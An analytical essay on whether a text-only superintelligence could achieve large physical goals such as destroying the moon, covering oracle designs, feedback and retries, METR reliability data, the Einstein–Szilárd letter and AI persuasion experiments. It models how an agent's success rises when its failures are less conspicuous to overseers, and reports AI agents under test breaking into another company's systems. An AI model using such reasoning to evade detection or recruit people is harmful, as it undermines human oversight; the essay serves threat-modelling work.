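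How much an agent can do with a short text output depends partly on how many systems respond to short codes. People built bank accounts, safes and missile systems to work this way, but no such code exists for the moon. Short pieces of technical knowledge can also have large effects. It takes very few bits to specify the catalyst for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, yet knowing it let chemists produce fertiliser and explosives in huge quantities. A workable design for a self-replicating factory would likewise be tiny compared with the industry that could grow from it.

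The objection to this wider version is that such knowledge is hard to obtain. Chemists found the catalyst by running many experiments, and the industry that used it already had high-pressure vessels and trained staff. If the count includes everything that had to be known beforehand, the total is much more than a few bits. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people do, but it would still need new measurements where the existing data don't settle the answer. Access to results may therefore matter more to a text-only system than a wider output channel.

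### The range of channels

The channels below run roughly from the narrowest to the widest.

| Output channel | Who or what acts | Judgement in between | Feedback to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit oracle | The person who asked | The asker chose the question and decides what to do about the answer | None, unless later questions give it away |
| Choice from a fixed list | The operators | The operators wrote the list and left out risky answers | In some designs, a score for the answer |
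| One document for one reader | The reader | One person, who can take time and ask for advice | None |
| Public posts without replies | Anyone who reads them | Each reader separately, as well as moderators and police | None |
| Conversation | The other party | The other party, again at every message | A reply to each message |
| Code, orders and payments | Computers, banks and suppliers | Mostly permissions and limits that people set beforehand | Results and error messages, often within seconds |
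| Direct control of robots | Motors | Safety limits, and anyone who can press a stop button | Sensor readings, many times a second |

### Oracles

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. If the oracle gives one-bit answers, the user also decides what the two answers mean. Even a one-bit oracle is not very limited, though, if people keep asking it questions. It could spell out the 600,000-bit book in 600,000 answers, and a user who kept asking questions like "is the next letter in the first half of the alphabet?" would end up with a text that nobody had approved.

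A low-bandwidth oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which proposed this kind of oracle, therefore describes it as crucial that the oracle is rewarded only for its next answer and has no stake in what happens later. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Unless they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles could collude on a harmful 10-bit message.

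Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest drawing up the list of allowed answers by estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones. This length is hard to estimate because whether a message is harmful depends on what the reader already knows and controls. Their example of a suitable list is the companies on a stock exchange, from which the oracle must pick the share that will do best over the next week. The oracle scores 1 for naming the best share, 0 for naming the worst, and evenly spaced values in between for the others. But if investors buy whatever share the oracle names, its answer helps to bring about the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely.

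Limiting the system to a fixed list of answers would make the moon's destruction very hard to bring about, provided that whoever wrote the list took care to leave out anything that would help. Armstrong and O'Rourke also imagine asking an oracle which research project is most likely to succeed, then funding its choice alongside a random one for comparison. If self-copying machines were among the projects, a single answer could direct years of work towards them, though the people doing the work would still have to find the design themselves.

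An oracle that writes a whole document has far more freedom. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when an oracle's reward depends on its answer coming true, freedom in phrasing may let it write a self-fulfilling answer. Someone who asks about future risks wants the opposite, a warning that proves false because people act on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to manipulate readers, so its output channel can carry as much information as the operators like. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Only these hidden answers earn a reward, so an oracle that maximizes its reward should predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

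They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 made-up companies. When nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number. When the public saw it, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. A company due to make 6 would make 7.8 if the oracle announced 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions could announce 10.5, and the profit would then be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict almost perfectly the profits companies made when nobody saw its predictions, but its public predictions stayed wrong, as intended.

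The drawback is that somebody must be able to check the answer when it is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is informative only if the operators test the treatment when they haven't seen the answer. Similarly, the oracle could earn its reward for predicting how well a new lunar factory would work only if somebody built the factory without reading the prediction. The design therefore suits forecasts better than plans for machines on that scale.

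### Posts and conversations

If the agent can post publicly, it can write for anyone with the right skills, money or grudge, and it needs only some of them to act. Readers who object can raise the alarm, but they can't stop others from reading the posts. Estimating how many people would act on them requires evidence on persuasion.

An agent that posts without seeing any response is an open-loop controller. Touchette and Lloyd prove that choosing at random among blind actions cannot beat the best single one, so the agent could not make up for the missing feedback by varying its posts at random. Instructions for every contingency would soon become unmanageable, since a project with 20 uncertain steps, with two possible outcomes each, has about a million possible courses. The alternative is to tell readers how to find and correct mistakes themselves. The readers then have the feedback that the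 agent lacks, and the project depends more on their ability than on the agent's.

An agent that can't see replies may still have other observation channels, such as the news, web searches or satellite pictures. Some of them would show whether a factory was being built. However, these channels are slow and rarely explain why a machine has failed.

Two-way conversation helps the agent more than a larger audience does. A text-only agent can ask an engineer to run a test, read the measurements she types back, and change the design. This lets it observe physical results through her work and instruments. If she writes 280 characters, she may send only about 280 bits, but those bits can show whether the design works. The agent also gains by Ashby's measure, because it can choose a different response to each fault.

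Conversation also gives the other party more chances to stop than a single document does. During a long exchange, the engineer can notice that the requests are strange, compare them with earlier ones, or show them to a colleague. But the agent can try to answer any doubts she expresses. Whether conversation favours the agent therefore depends on how openly she expresses her doubts and whether she can check what it tells her.

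### Text that machines execute

When a computer executes the text, people exercise their judgement beforehand, by deciding which programs may run, which accounts they may use and how much money they may spend. Banks do look for fraud and suppliers can refuse an order, but routine transactions may go through without anyone reading them. An agent with such permissions can act thousands of times without persuading anybody again. (What it could buy or hire in this way is a separate matter.)

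Code is a particularly good channel for learning because error messages usually let the agent find out within seconds that a program has failed and try another version. But much of this feedback is about other software. A simulation of a rocket engine can run overnight, but it can show only what follows from its equations and data, so somebody still has to test a real engine to find out whether the simulation left something out.

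Direct control of robots adds feedback from the physical world. A robot arm that meets unexpected resistance can send a signal at once, and the agent can correct the movement before anything breaks. The agent would no longer need a human to notice the problem, describe it and agree to fix it.

Controlling robots on the moon is more like writing instructions than it may seem. A signal takes almost 2.6 seconds to travel from Earth to the moon and back, so a machine there has to react on its own to anything that needs a faster response, such as losing its balance on loose soil. The agent on Earth sends commands like "dig a trench two metres long here", which can be text. Whether a text-only system could do the same work as one with robots on the moon therefore depends largely on whether such robots exist and accept its commands.

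### Is text a narrow channel?

One argument is that restricting a system to text restricts it very little, because engineering designs, computer programs, contracts, laws, purchase orders and the instructions for many machine tools can all be written as text. Even a photograph can be encoded this way. With a 64-character alphabet, each one-byte character carries six bits of the image file, so the encoded version is only a third longer than the original. On this view, a text-only system can express practically anything that an engineer could put on a computer.

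The argument is right about what text can express. The usual reply is that a posted design does nothing until somebody decides to build it. Two systems could output the same file, one as a post and the other directly to a factory's machines, but somebody would have to find the post, believe the design was worth the cost, and use a factory to make it.

The reply is strongest for goals that require building something, such as a lunar industry, because people would have to make many deliberate decisions after reading the agent's text. It is weaker where people have decided in advance how they will respond. For example, if a supplier ships any paid order, the agent only needs to meet the supplier's conditions.

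A channel can also widen. If one reader copies a program from a post and runs it, the agent has some of the powers of a system that executes code, even though its designers allowed it only to post. If another reader agrees to report what the program does, the agent also gets feedback. To keep a system to one channel, its operators would have to restrict what readers do with its text, which is practically impossible once the text is public. Users who have to run every program by hand will also be tempted to let the system do it, and a company that refuses may lose customers to one that agrees. These pressures make a wider channel likely, but people can only give the agent access to equipment that exists, which includes laptops but not a factory on the moon.

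The output channel greatly affects how fast the agent can act and how often it needs someone else to make a new decision. The amount of information it can send matters much less once it can write at length. If the agent could only write posts that nobody answered, it would have to rely on readers who could manage most of the project without it. It would be in a much better position if it could talk with a few capable engineers, even if it wrote far less.

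### How AI systems are connected in 2026

Many AI systems in 2026 can run code and use online tools, so they are not text-only in the strict sense of only being able to post. They still operate these tools through text. The language model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software recognises the command, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The model may then issue another command.

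What a model can do depends on the product it is used in. The same model may only chat in one product but edit files, send emails or operate a web browser in another, where a developer has connected it to software that accepts those commands. The developer can require a person to approve each command, which slows the work down, or allow whole classes of commands in advance. Changing these settings can quickly expand what the model can do without making it more intelligent.

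AI systems with wider output channels have already caused harm that their developers did not want. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

Destroying the moon would be easier for an agent that can run code and use online tools, as many current systems can, than for one that can only post text. These tools would let it do calculations, run simulations and write to many people at once, but it would still have to rely on other people for a mine, a launch pad or a chip factory.

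## What does each further layer of indirection cost?

An agent that needs other people to build a mine, a launch pad and a chip factory depends on a long chain of steps, and one failed step can end the plan. In the simplest model, the plan has $n$ independent steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and they all succeed with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
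|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right will probably fail at a ten-step plan. People often cite this as a reason to doubt long plans, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They solve it for the length of chain that an agent can complete with probability $s$:

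$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent has an even chance of completing a chain of about 7 steps if each step succeeds with probability $p=0.9$, 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and 693 at $p=0.999$. Reducing the error rate per step tenfold lets it manage a chain about ten times as long, so a small increase in $p$ can greatly improve a long plan's chance of success.

The number of steps depends partly on how the plan is described. Getting an engineer to test a valve may be counted as one step with an 81% chance of success, or as two steps (she agrees, she runs the test) with a 90% chance each. It would be a mistake to estimate 90% for the whole task, then divide it into ten smaller steps and give each of those 90% too.

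### Retries

The simple model also treats the first failure as final. In practice, an agent whose order a supplier turns down can write to another supplier. Suppose the agent can keep trying until a step succeeds, but each failure has a probability $d$ of being the one that somebody notices and that ends the plan. An attempt then succeeds with probability $p$ and ends the plan with probability $(1-p)d$. Otherwise the agent is back where it started. Its chance $q$ of eventually completing the step therefore satisfies

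$$q=p+(1-p)(1-d)\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and no retries, a ten-step chain succeeds about one time in a thousand. With retries, it succeeds about 39% of the time if $d=0.1$ and about 90% of the time if $d=0.01$.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, $d=0.1$ | Ten steps, $d=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% | 42.2% |
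| 0.5 | 0.1% | 38.6% | 90.5% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 89.5% | 98.9% |

An agent that fails nine times in ten can do slightly better than one that fails half the time, if its failures are ten times less likely to get it stopped. Being stopped can therefore matter more than failing. The odds of completing a step are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{d}\times\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so making failures ten times less conspicuous helps as much as making the odds of each attempt ten times better. Many failures in an engineering project are inconspicuous anyway. Nobody investigates an unanswered email or a quotation that came in too high, but a rocket that blows up over a town is another matter.

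The model doesn't include the time that retries take. An agent with $p=0.1$ and $d=0.01$ needs about nine attempts per step, or 92 for the whole chain. If each attempt takes three months and only one can run at a time, the plan takes 23 years. If there is also a 2% chance each year that somebody shuts the computer down for an unrelated reason, such as the owner going bankrupt, the computer has a 63% chance of still running at the end, and the plan's chance of success falls from 42% to roughly 27%. Success can also attract attention, since a working mine is much easier to notice than a failed attempt to open one.

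### Where independence breaks down

Both models assume that the agent can learn nothing about its next attempt from the result of the previous one. This assumption is often false, and the consequences depend on whether the two attempts are at different steps or the same one.

When the results of different steps are correlated, a long chain usually has a better chance of success than $p^n$. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every step is certain to work, and otherwise each step has an 80% chance. Each step then has a 90% chance on average, but a ten-step chain succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 35% if the steps were independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. For example, an agent that has already persuaded nine suppliers probably has a better than average chance with the tenth.

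Retries help less when repeated attempts at the same step are correlated. In the extreme case, half of all steps work the first time and the rest never work. The average chance that a step succeeds is still 0.5, but retrying is useless, so the ten-step chain again succeeds only about once in a thousand times.

Current AI systems fall between independence and this extreme. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, had them attempt the same software tasks several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses the results for 26 systems and 228 tasks. If every run were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. A system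 that has failed at a task is therefore more likely to fail again than one would expect from the task's length.

These were fresh runs of the same task, but an agent that learns why it failed can try something else. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that AI systems had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

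Different plans' chances of being stopped are also correlated, because after one fails and is exposed, people may go through everything else the agent has written. If three plans were independent and each had a 39% chance of working, there would be a 77% chance that at least one works. But if they all use the same bank account, or if exposing one leads people to the others, the second and third add much less.

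### What feedback changes

An agent can retry a single step only if it finds out which step failed. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. If the agent learns only at the end whether the whole chain worked, it must run the chain 1,024 times on average. If it learns the result of each step before starting the next, it needs about 20 attempts at single steps. The advantage grows with longer chains. With 20 steps, the averages are about a million runs of the whole chain and 40 attempts at single steps.

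So a layer of indirection hinders the agent much less if the agent can see what happened at that layer. In METR's tests, AI systems still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to find the relevant information themselves. Feedback also can't fix some problems.

#### Delay

Suppose a warehouse is ten crates short, and every month its manager orders as many crates as the latest report shows missing, or sends back as many as it shows in surplus. If the report is up to date, the stock is right a month later. If the report is always a month old, the manager keeps ordering after the shortage is gone, and the stock swings forever between ten too many and ten too few. If it is always two months old, the swings grow, first to 20 too many and then to 40 too few.

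A cleverer manager would subtract the orders already placed, which solves the problem completely as long as nothing else changes. Although a manager can correct for a known delay this way, no amount of intelligence would let him work out everything that has happened since the report. If some of the crates burned the next morning, he wouldn't find out until the next report came.

Each layer adds delay. If a question takes a week to pass down through each of ten layers and the answer takes a week to pass back up through each, the agent waits 20 weeks, no matter how fast it thinks. It could save most of that time by writing directly to the welder at the bottom, though the managers in between may object.

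#### Intermediaries with aims of their own

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who wants something different and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Here the text-only system is the principal and its intermediaries are the agents. If each layer of intermediaries diverts a tenth of the money it receives to its own purposes, 59% reaches the work after five layers and 35% after ten. The chance of completing ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, is also 35%.

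Diverted money may be harder to notice than a failed step, which is usually obvious. The woman who had her house built by letter checked the builder's work using the builder's own photographs, so a builder who had skimped on the foundations could choose what to show her. She could hire a surveyor, but then she would have to trust the surveyor. Paying by results works only for results she can measure, and an engineer who gets a bonus for every successful test may stick to easy tests.

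People whose aims differ from the agent's can still do what it needs. A company that wants to sell metal made on the moon would build mines and furnaces there without any encouragement to destroy anything. The agent's problem would come later, when the company had a profitable industry and no reason to take the next step.

#### Unpredictability

In some stories about superintelligence, the agent avoids all of these difficulties by working everything out in advance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person, starting a sequence of events that no human could understand. An agent that could plan like this would not need feedback or willing helpers.

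The research group AI Impacts argues that chaos limits even a superintelligence's forecasts. A standard illustration is a pinball table on which the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If the position is known to a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction will be more than a centimetre off after three collisions. Knowing the position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, only delays an error that large until the twelfth collision.

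Some human behaviour is easy to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies, and calls it clearly false that nobody can predict anything about human behaviour far ahead. We can safely guess that a woman with a mortgage will go to work next Tuesday, but not what she will say at lunch. Every step in the story about the tone of voice requires a prediction of the second kind.

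The usual reply is that good plans avoid relying on unpredictable things. For example, people build roofs because they can't forecast next month's weather. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that humans can't make plans that work either. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that control doesn't require perfect prediction. A controller that can see where a tiny difference would change the outcome can focus on keeping the system away from those points.

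This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but it doesn't make the story about the tone of voice plausible. Somebody has to build the roof, and a pinball player has to watch the ball and have working flippers. An agent that plans this way again needs feedback and help, with the drawbacks of both.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. If inspectors roll dice to choose which factory to visit, the agent can't predict where they will go, however clever it is. It would have to keep every factory ready for inspection all the time or accept a higher $d$.

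### How AI agents fail on long tasks

METR's measurements make it possible to compare the simple chain with the behaviour of real AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, and then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This is the system's 50% time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, with the minutes measured by how long a human would take. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

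$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with $h$ as the half-life. It is also $p^n$ with one-minute steps, and dividing the task into hours or seconds instead gives the same answer. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord's constant-rate model predicts that a system's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's model implies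 about three times, so it overestimates how reliable the systems are on shorter tasks.

Ord also noticed that humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. He suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. The figures may also have combined people of different ability.

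#### The constant rate in 2026

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that failure becomes less likely as a task continues. Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With $k=1$ this is Ord's original model, in which the failure rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls during a task, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. At four times its 50% horizon, a system with $k=0.6$ succeeds 20% of the time, where a constant rate would give 6%. On tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, it does worse than it would at a constant rate. Its 99% horizon is about 1,200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared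 with about 70 times at a constant rate.

Ord warned that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the data are. He concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain. A long chain of steps would require that sort of reliability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) formally sets out a further problem with inferring a falling failure rate from such curves. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. Each group has a constant failure rate. The average success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two hours, but a constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour figure would predict 20% at two hours. Failure seems to become rarer because nearly all the successes at two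 hours are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The single task with the same chance of success would be more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

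Zhao applied this test to METR's data. No system's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate, but this doesn't show that no rate fell. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the intervals lay entirely on the side of a rising rate for the five most capable systems in METR's older data set and for three out of five in the newer set. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks for which METR had actually timed humans, this was true of none out of ten. The test also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that runs are independent once the task is fixed. Even a rising rate might only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a human needs for it.

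Ord's constant rate is therefore a reasonable first approximation for tasks near the 50% horizon, but a poor guide to the very high reliability that a long plan requires. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

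#### Counting steps directly

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring tasks in human time by counting steps instead. They gave each AI system a list of words, each with a number, then asked it to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most of the systems were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best system in this test had less than a 50% chance of having the correct total after 15 turns.

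Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task continued. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a system's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more new ones the system made. Systems that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could complete over 2,100 steps in a single turn, which corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps.

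Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine systems follow a hidden trail by calling a tool at each step to find the next one. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step trails but only 13% of the sixteen-step ones, compared with the 76% expected at a constant failure rate. This is some evidence that errors build up, though the systems were small or well behind the best of 2026. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are less useful because they don't follow from the formula given for them. A reliability of 61% per step means about 2% success over eight steps, not the 42% that Mittal reports.

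All of these tests measure the AI system's own mistakes. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and, as Ord points out, involve no other agents. A superintelligence might make very few mistakes, but people would still decide whether a mine gets planning permission. Historical cases are probably more informative about layers that consist of people.

### The Einstein–Szilárd letter

The best-known example of a short text with enormous physical consequences is probably the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned President Franklin D. Roosevelt that nuclear fission might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Six years later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

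The physicist Leo Szilárd started the chain. According to the history website Not Even Past, he first wanted Einstein to write to the Belgian Queen Mother, because the Belgian Congo had uranium that Germany might obtain. Szilárd had to explain nuclear chain reactions to Einstein, who had never thought of them. Einstein wouldn't write to the Queen Mother, so the physicist Eugene Wigner persuaded him to address a Belgian minister instead. Then Alexander Sachs, an adviser to Roosevelt, suggested a letter to the President. Szilárd had changed the addressee twice before anyone sent anything, and these changes took little effort because everyone involved could talk to each other.

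| When | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 1939 | Szilárd, Wigner, Einstein | Drafted the letter and gave it a famous signature |
| 11 October 1939 | Sachs | Delivered it to Roosevelt in person, about ten weeks after Einstein signed it |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt | Set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium |
| 1940 and 1941 | The committee and its successors | Paid for research, beginning with a grant of $6,000 |
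| Late 1941 | Roosevelt | Approved a larger programme |
| Mid-1942 | Roosevelt and the Army | Put the Army Corps of Engineers in charge |
| 1942 to 1945 | Scientists, companies and construction workers | Built the plants, the reactors and the bombs |
| July and August 1945 | The Army and its air force | Tested one bomb and dropped two on Japan |

The project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the money paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and the plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4%. Even if the letter had contained a complete and correct bomb design, most of the expense would have remained. Physicists had also discovered fission only months before the letter, so the programme had to discover a great deal that nobody knew when it was written.

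#### How much the letter caused

In *FDR and the bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2016) identifies three decisions by Roosevelt: to form a committee in 1939, to expand the work in late 1941 and to transfer it to the Army in 1942. Only the first was a response to Einstein's letter, and the committee's work was exploratory. The decisions that led to the factories came two years later, when there were other reasons for them.

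One reason was research in Britain. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most people had assumed. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. Its report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. This work didn't depend on Einstein's letter, and the report helped convince the scientists who advised Roosevelt. In December 1941, the United States entered the war, which made very large sums available for weapons.

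In *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, Wellerstein argues that Einstein mattered less to the invention of the bomb than people tend to think. Several countries had physicists who knew about fission and governments that wanted weapons. Even if Szilárd had stayed at home, somebody would very likely have built an atomic bomb within a few years.

The letter may have mattered much more to when the atomic bomb was built than to whether anyone ever built one. The war with Japan ended within weeks of the first test, so a project that finished a year later would probably have been too late for it. If the early committee brought the bomb forward by even a few months, the letter may have been necessary for Hiroshima. But the committee moved slowly, and it is hard to tell whether it saved time or lost it by giving the impression that somebody was already dealing with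 the problem.

The case is also a biased sample, because people remember this letter for the bomb that followed, and nobody counts the letters that proposed new weapons to heads of government and led to nothing. This letter had a famous author, it went to a President who was already worried about Germany, and its proposal suited what his government wanted. A letter proposing to destroy the moon would have none of these advantages.

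#### What happened to Szilárd's aims

Szilárd and Einstein acted because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, and the United States used its bombs against Japan. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019) quotes Einstein as writing later that he would never have "moved a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail. The government did what the letter suggested but then used the result for its own purposes, which is a principal–agent loss on a very large scale.

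In March 1945, Szilárd tried again to steer the project, and Einstein wrote Roosevelt a letter of introduction for him. The historian Lisa Jardine's *Counterfactual Bomb* quotes the letter's concern about "the lack of adequate contact" between the scientists doing the work and the Cabinet members responsible for policy. Like the first letter, it went from Einstein to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, apparently without having read it. By then the factories were running, and the project no longer needed Szilárd's help.

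## Can text get people to act?

Szilárd's first letter worked partly because Roosevelt was already worried about Germany. A text-only system would often have to write to strangers who had no such reason to help. In large experiments in recent years, AI systems trying to persuade strangers by text changed many opinions and prompted small actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a pound. Nobody has tested whether they could persuade people to spend years working on a mine or a launch pad.

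### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments, using almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

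| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

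The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

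Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI systems were clearly more persuasive than the experts, but about half of the people who had opposed a proposal still did not support it after a conversation they were paid to have.

### Why the AI systems won

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. Their factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants' impression that a partner had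 lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, also suggested that the amount of information matters to persuasion. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made in such conversations were inaccurate.

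People's reading speed limits the advantage of writing quickly. At 250 words a minute, six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read, which is already half of a 14-minute conversation. A superintelligence couldn't gain much by writing more, so it would have to choose its words better.

The 2025 experiments also suggest diminishing returns from building larger models. Training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and at that rate another 10 points would take roughly two million times as much. But this trend is a poor guide to a superintelligence, since better training methods could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

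### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers had to type, and might have raised more by speaking. A text-only system may therefore face stronger competition outside the experiment, where its opponents can telephone or knock on the door.

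In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI system could get people to sign real petitions. The study used eight petitions and 14,779 participants in Britain. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

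The effect on a more tedious task was small. Participants could raise extra money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI made 2.3 more clicks on average. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

In the petition study, the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Combining all the strategies raised the rate by almost 24 points.

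Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An agent that needs a lunar mine would therefore probably do better to look for people who already want to build one than to persuade people who think it a waste of money. Some people do want to mine the moon, which makes the agent's task easier. But the experiments give little reason to think that an agent could get people to work for something they oppose.

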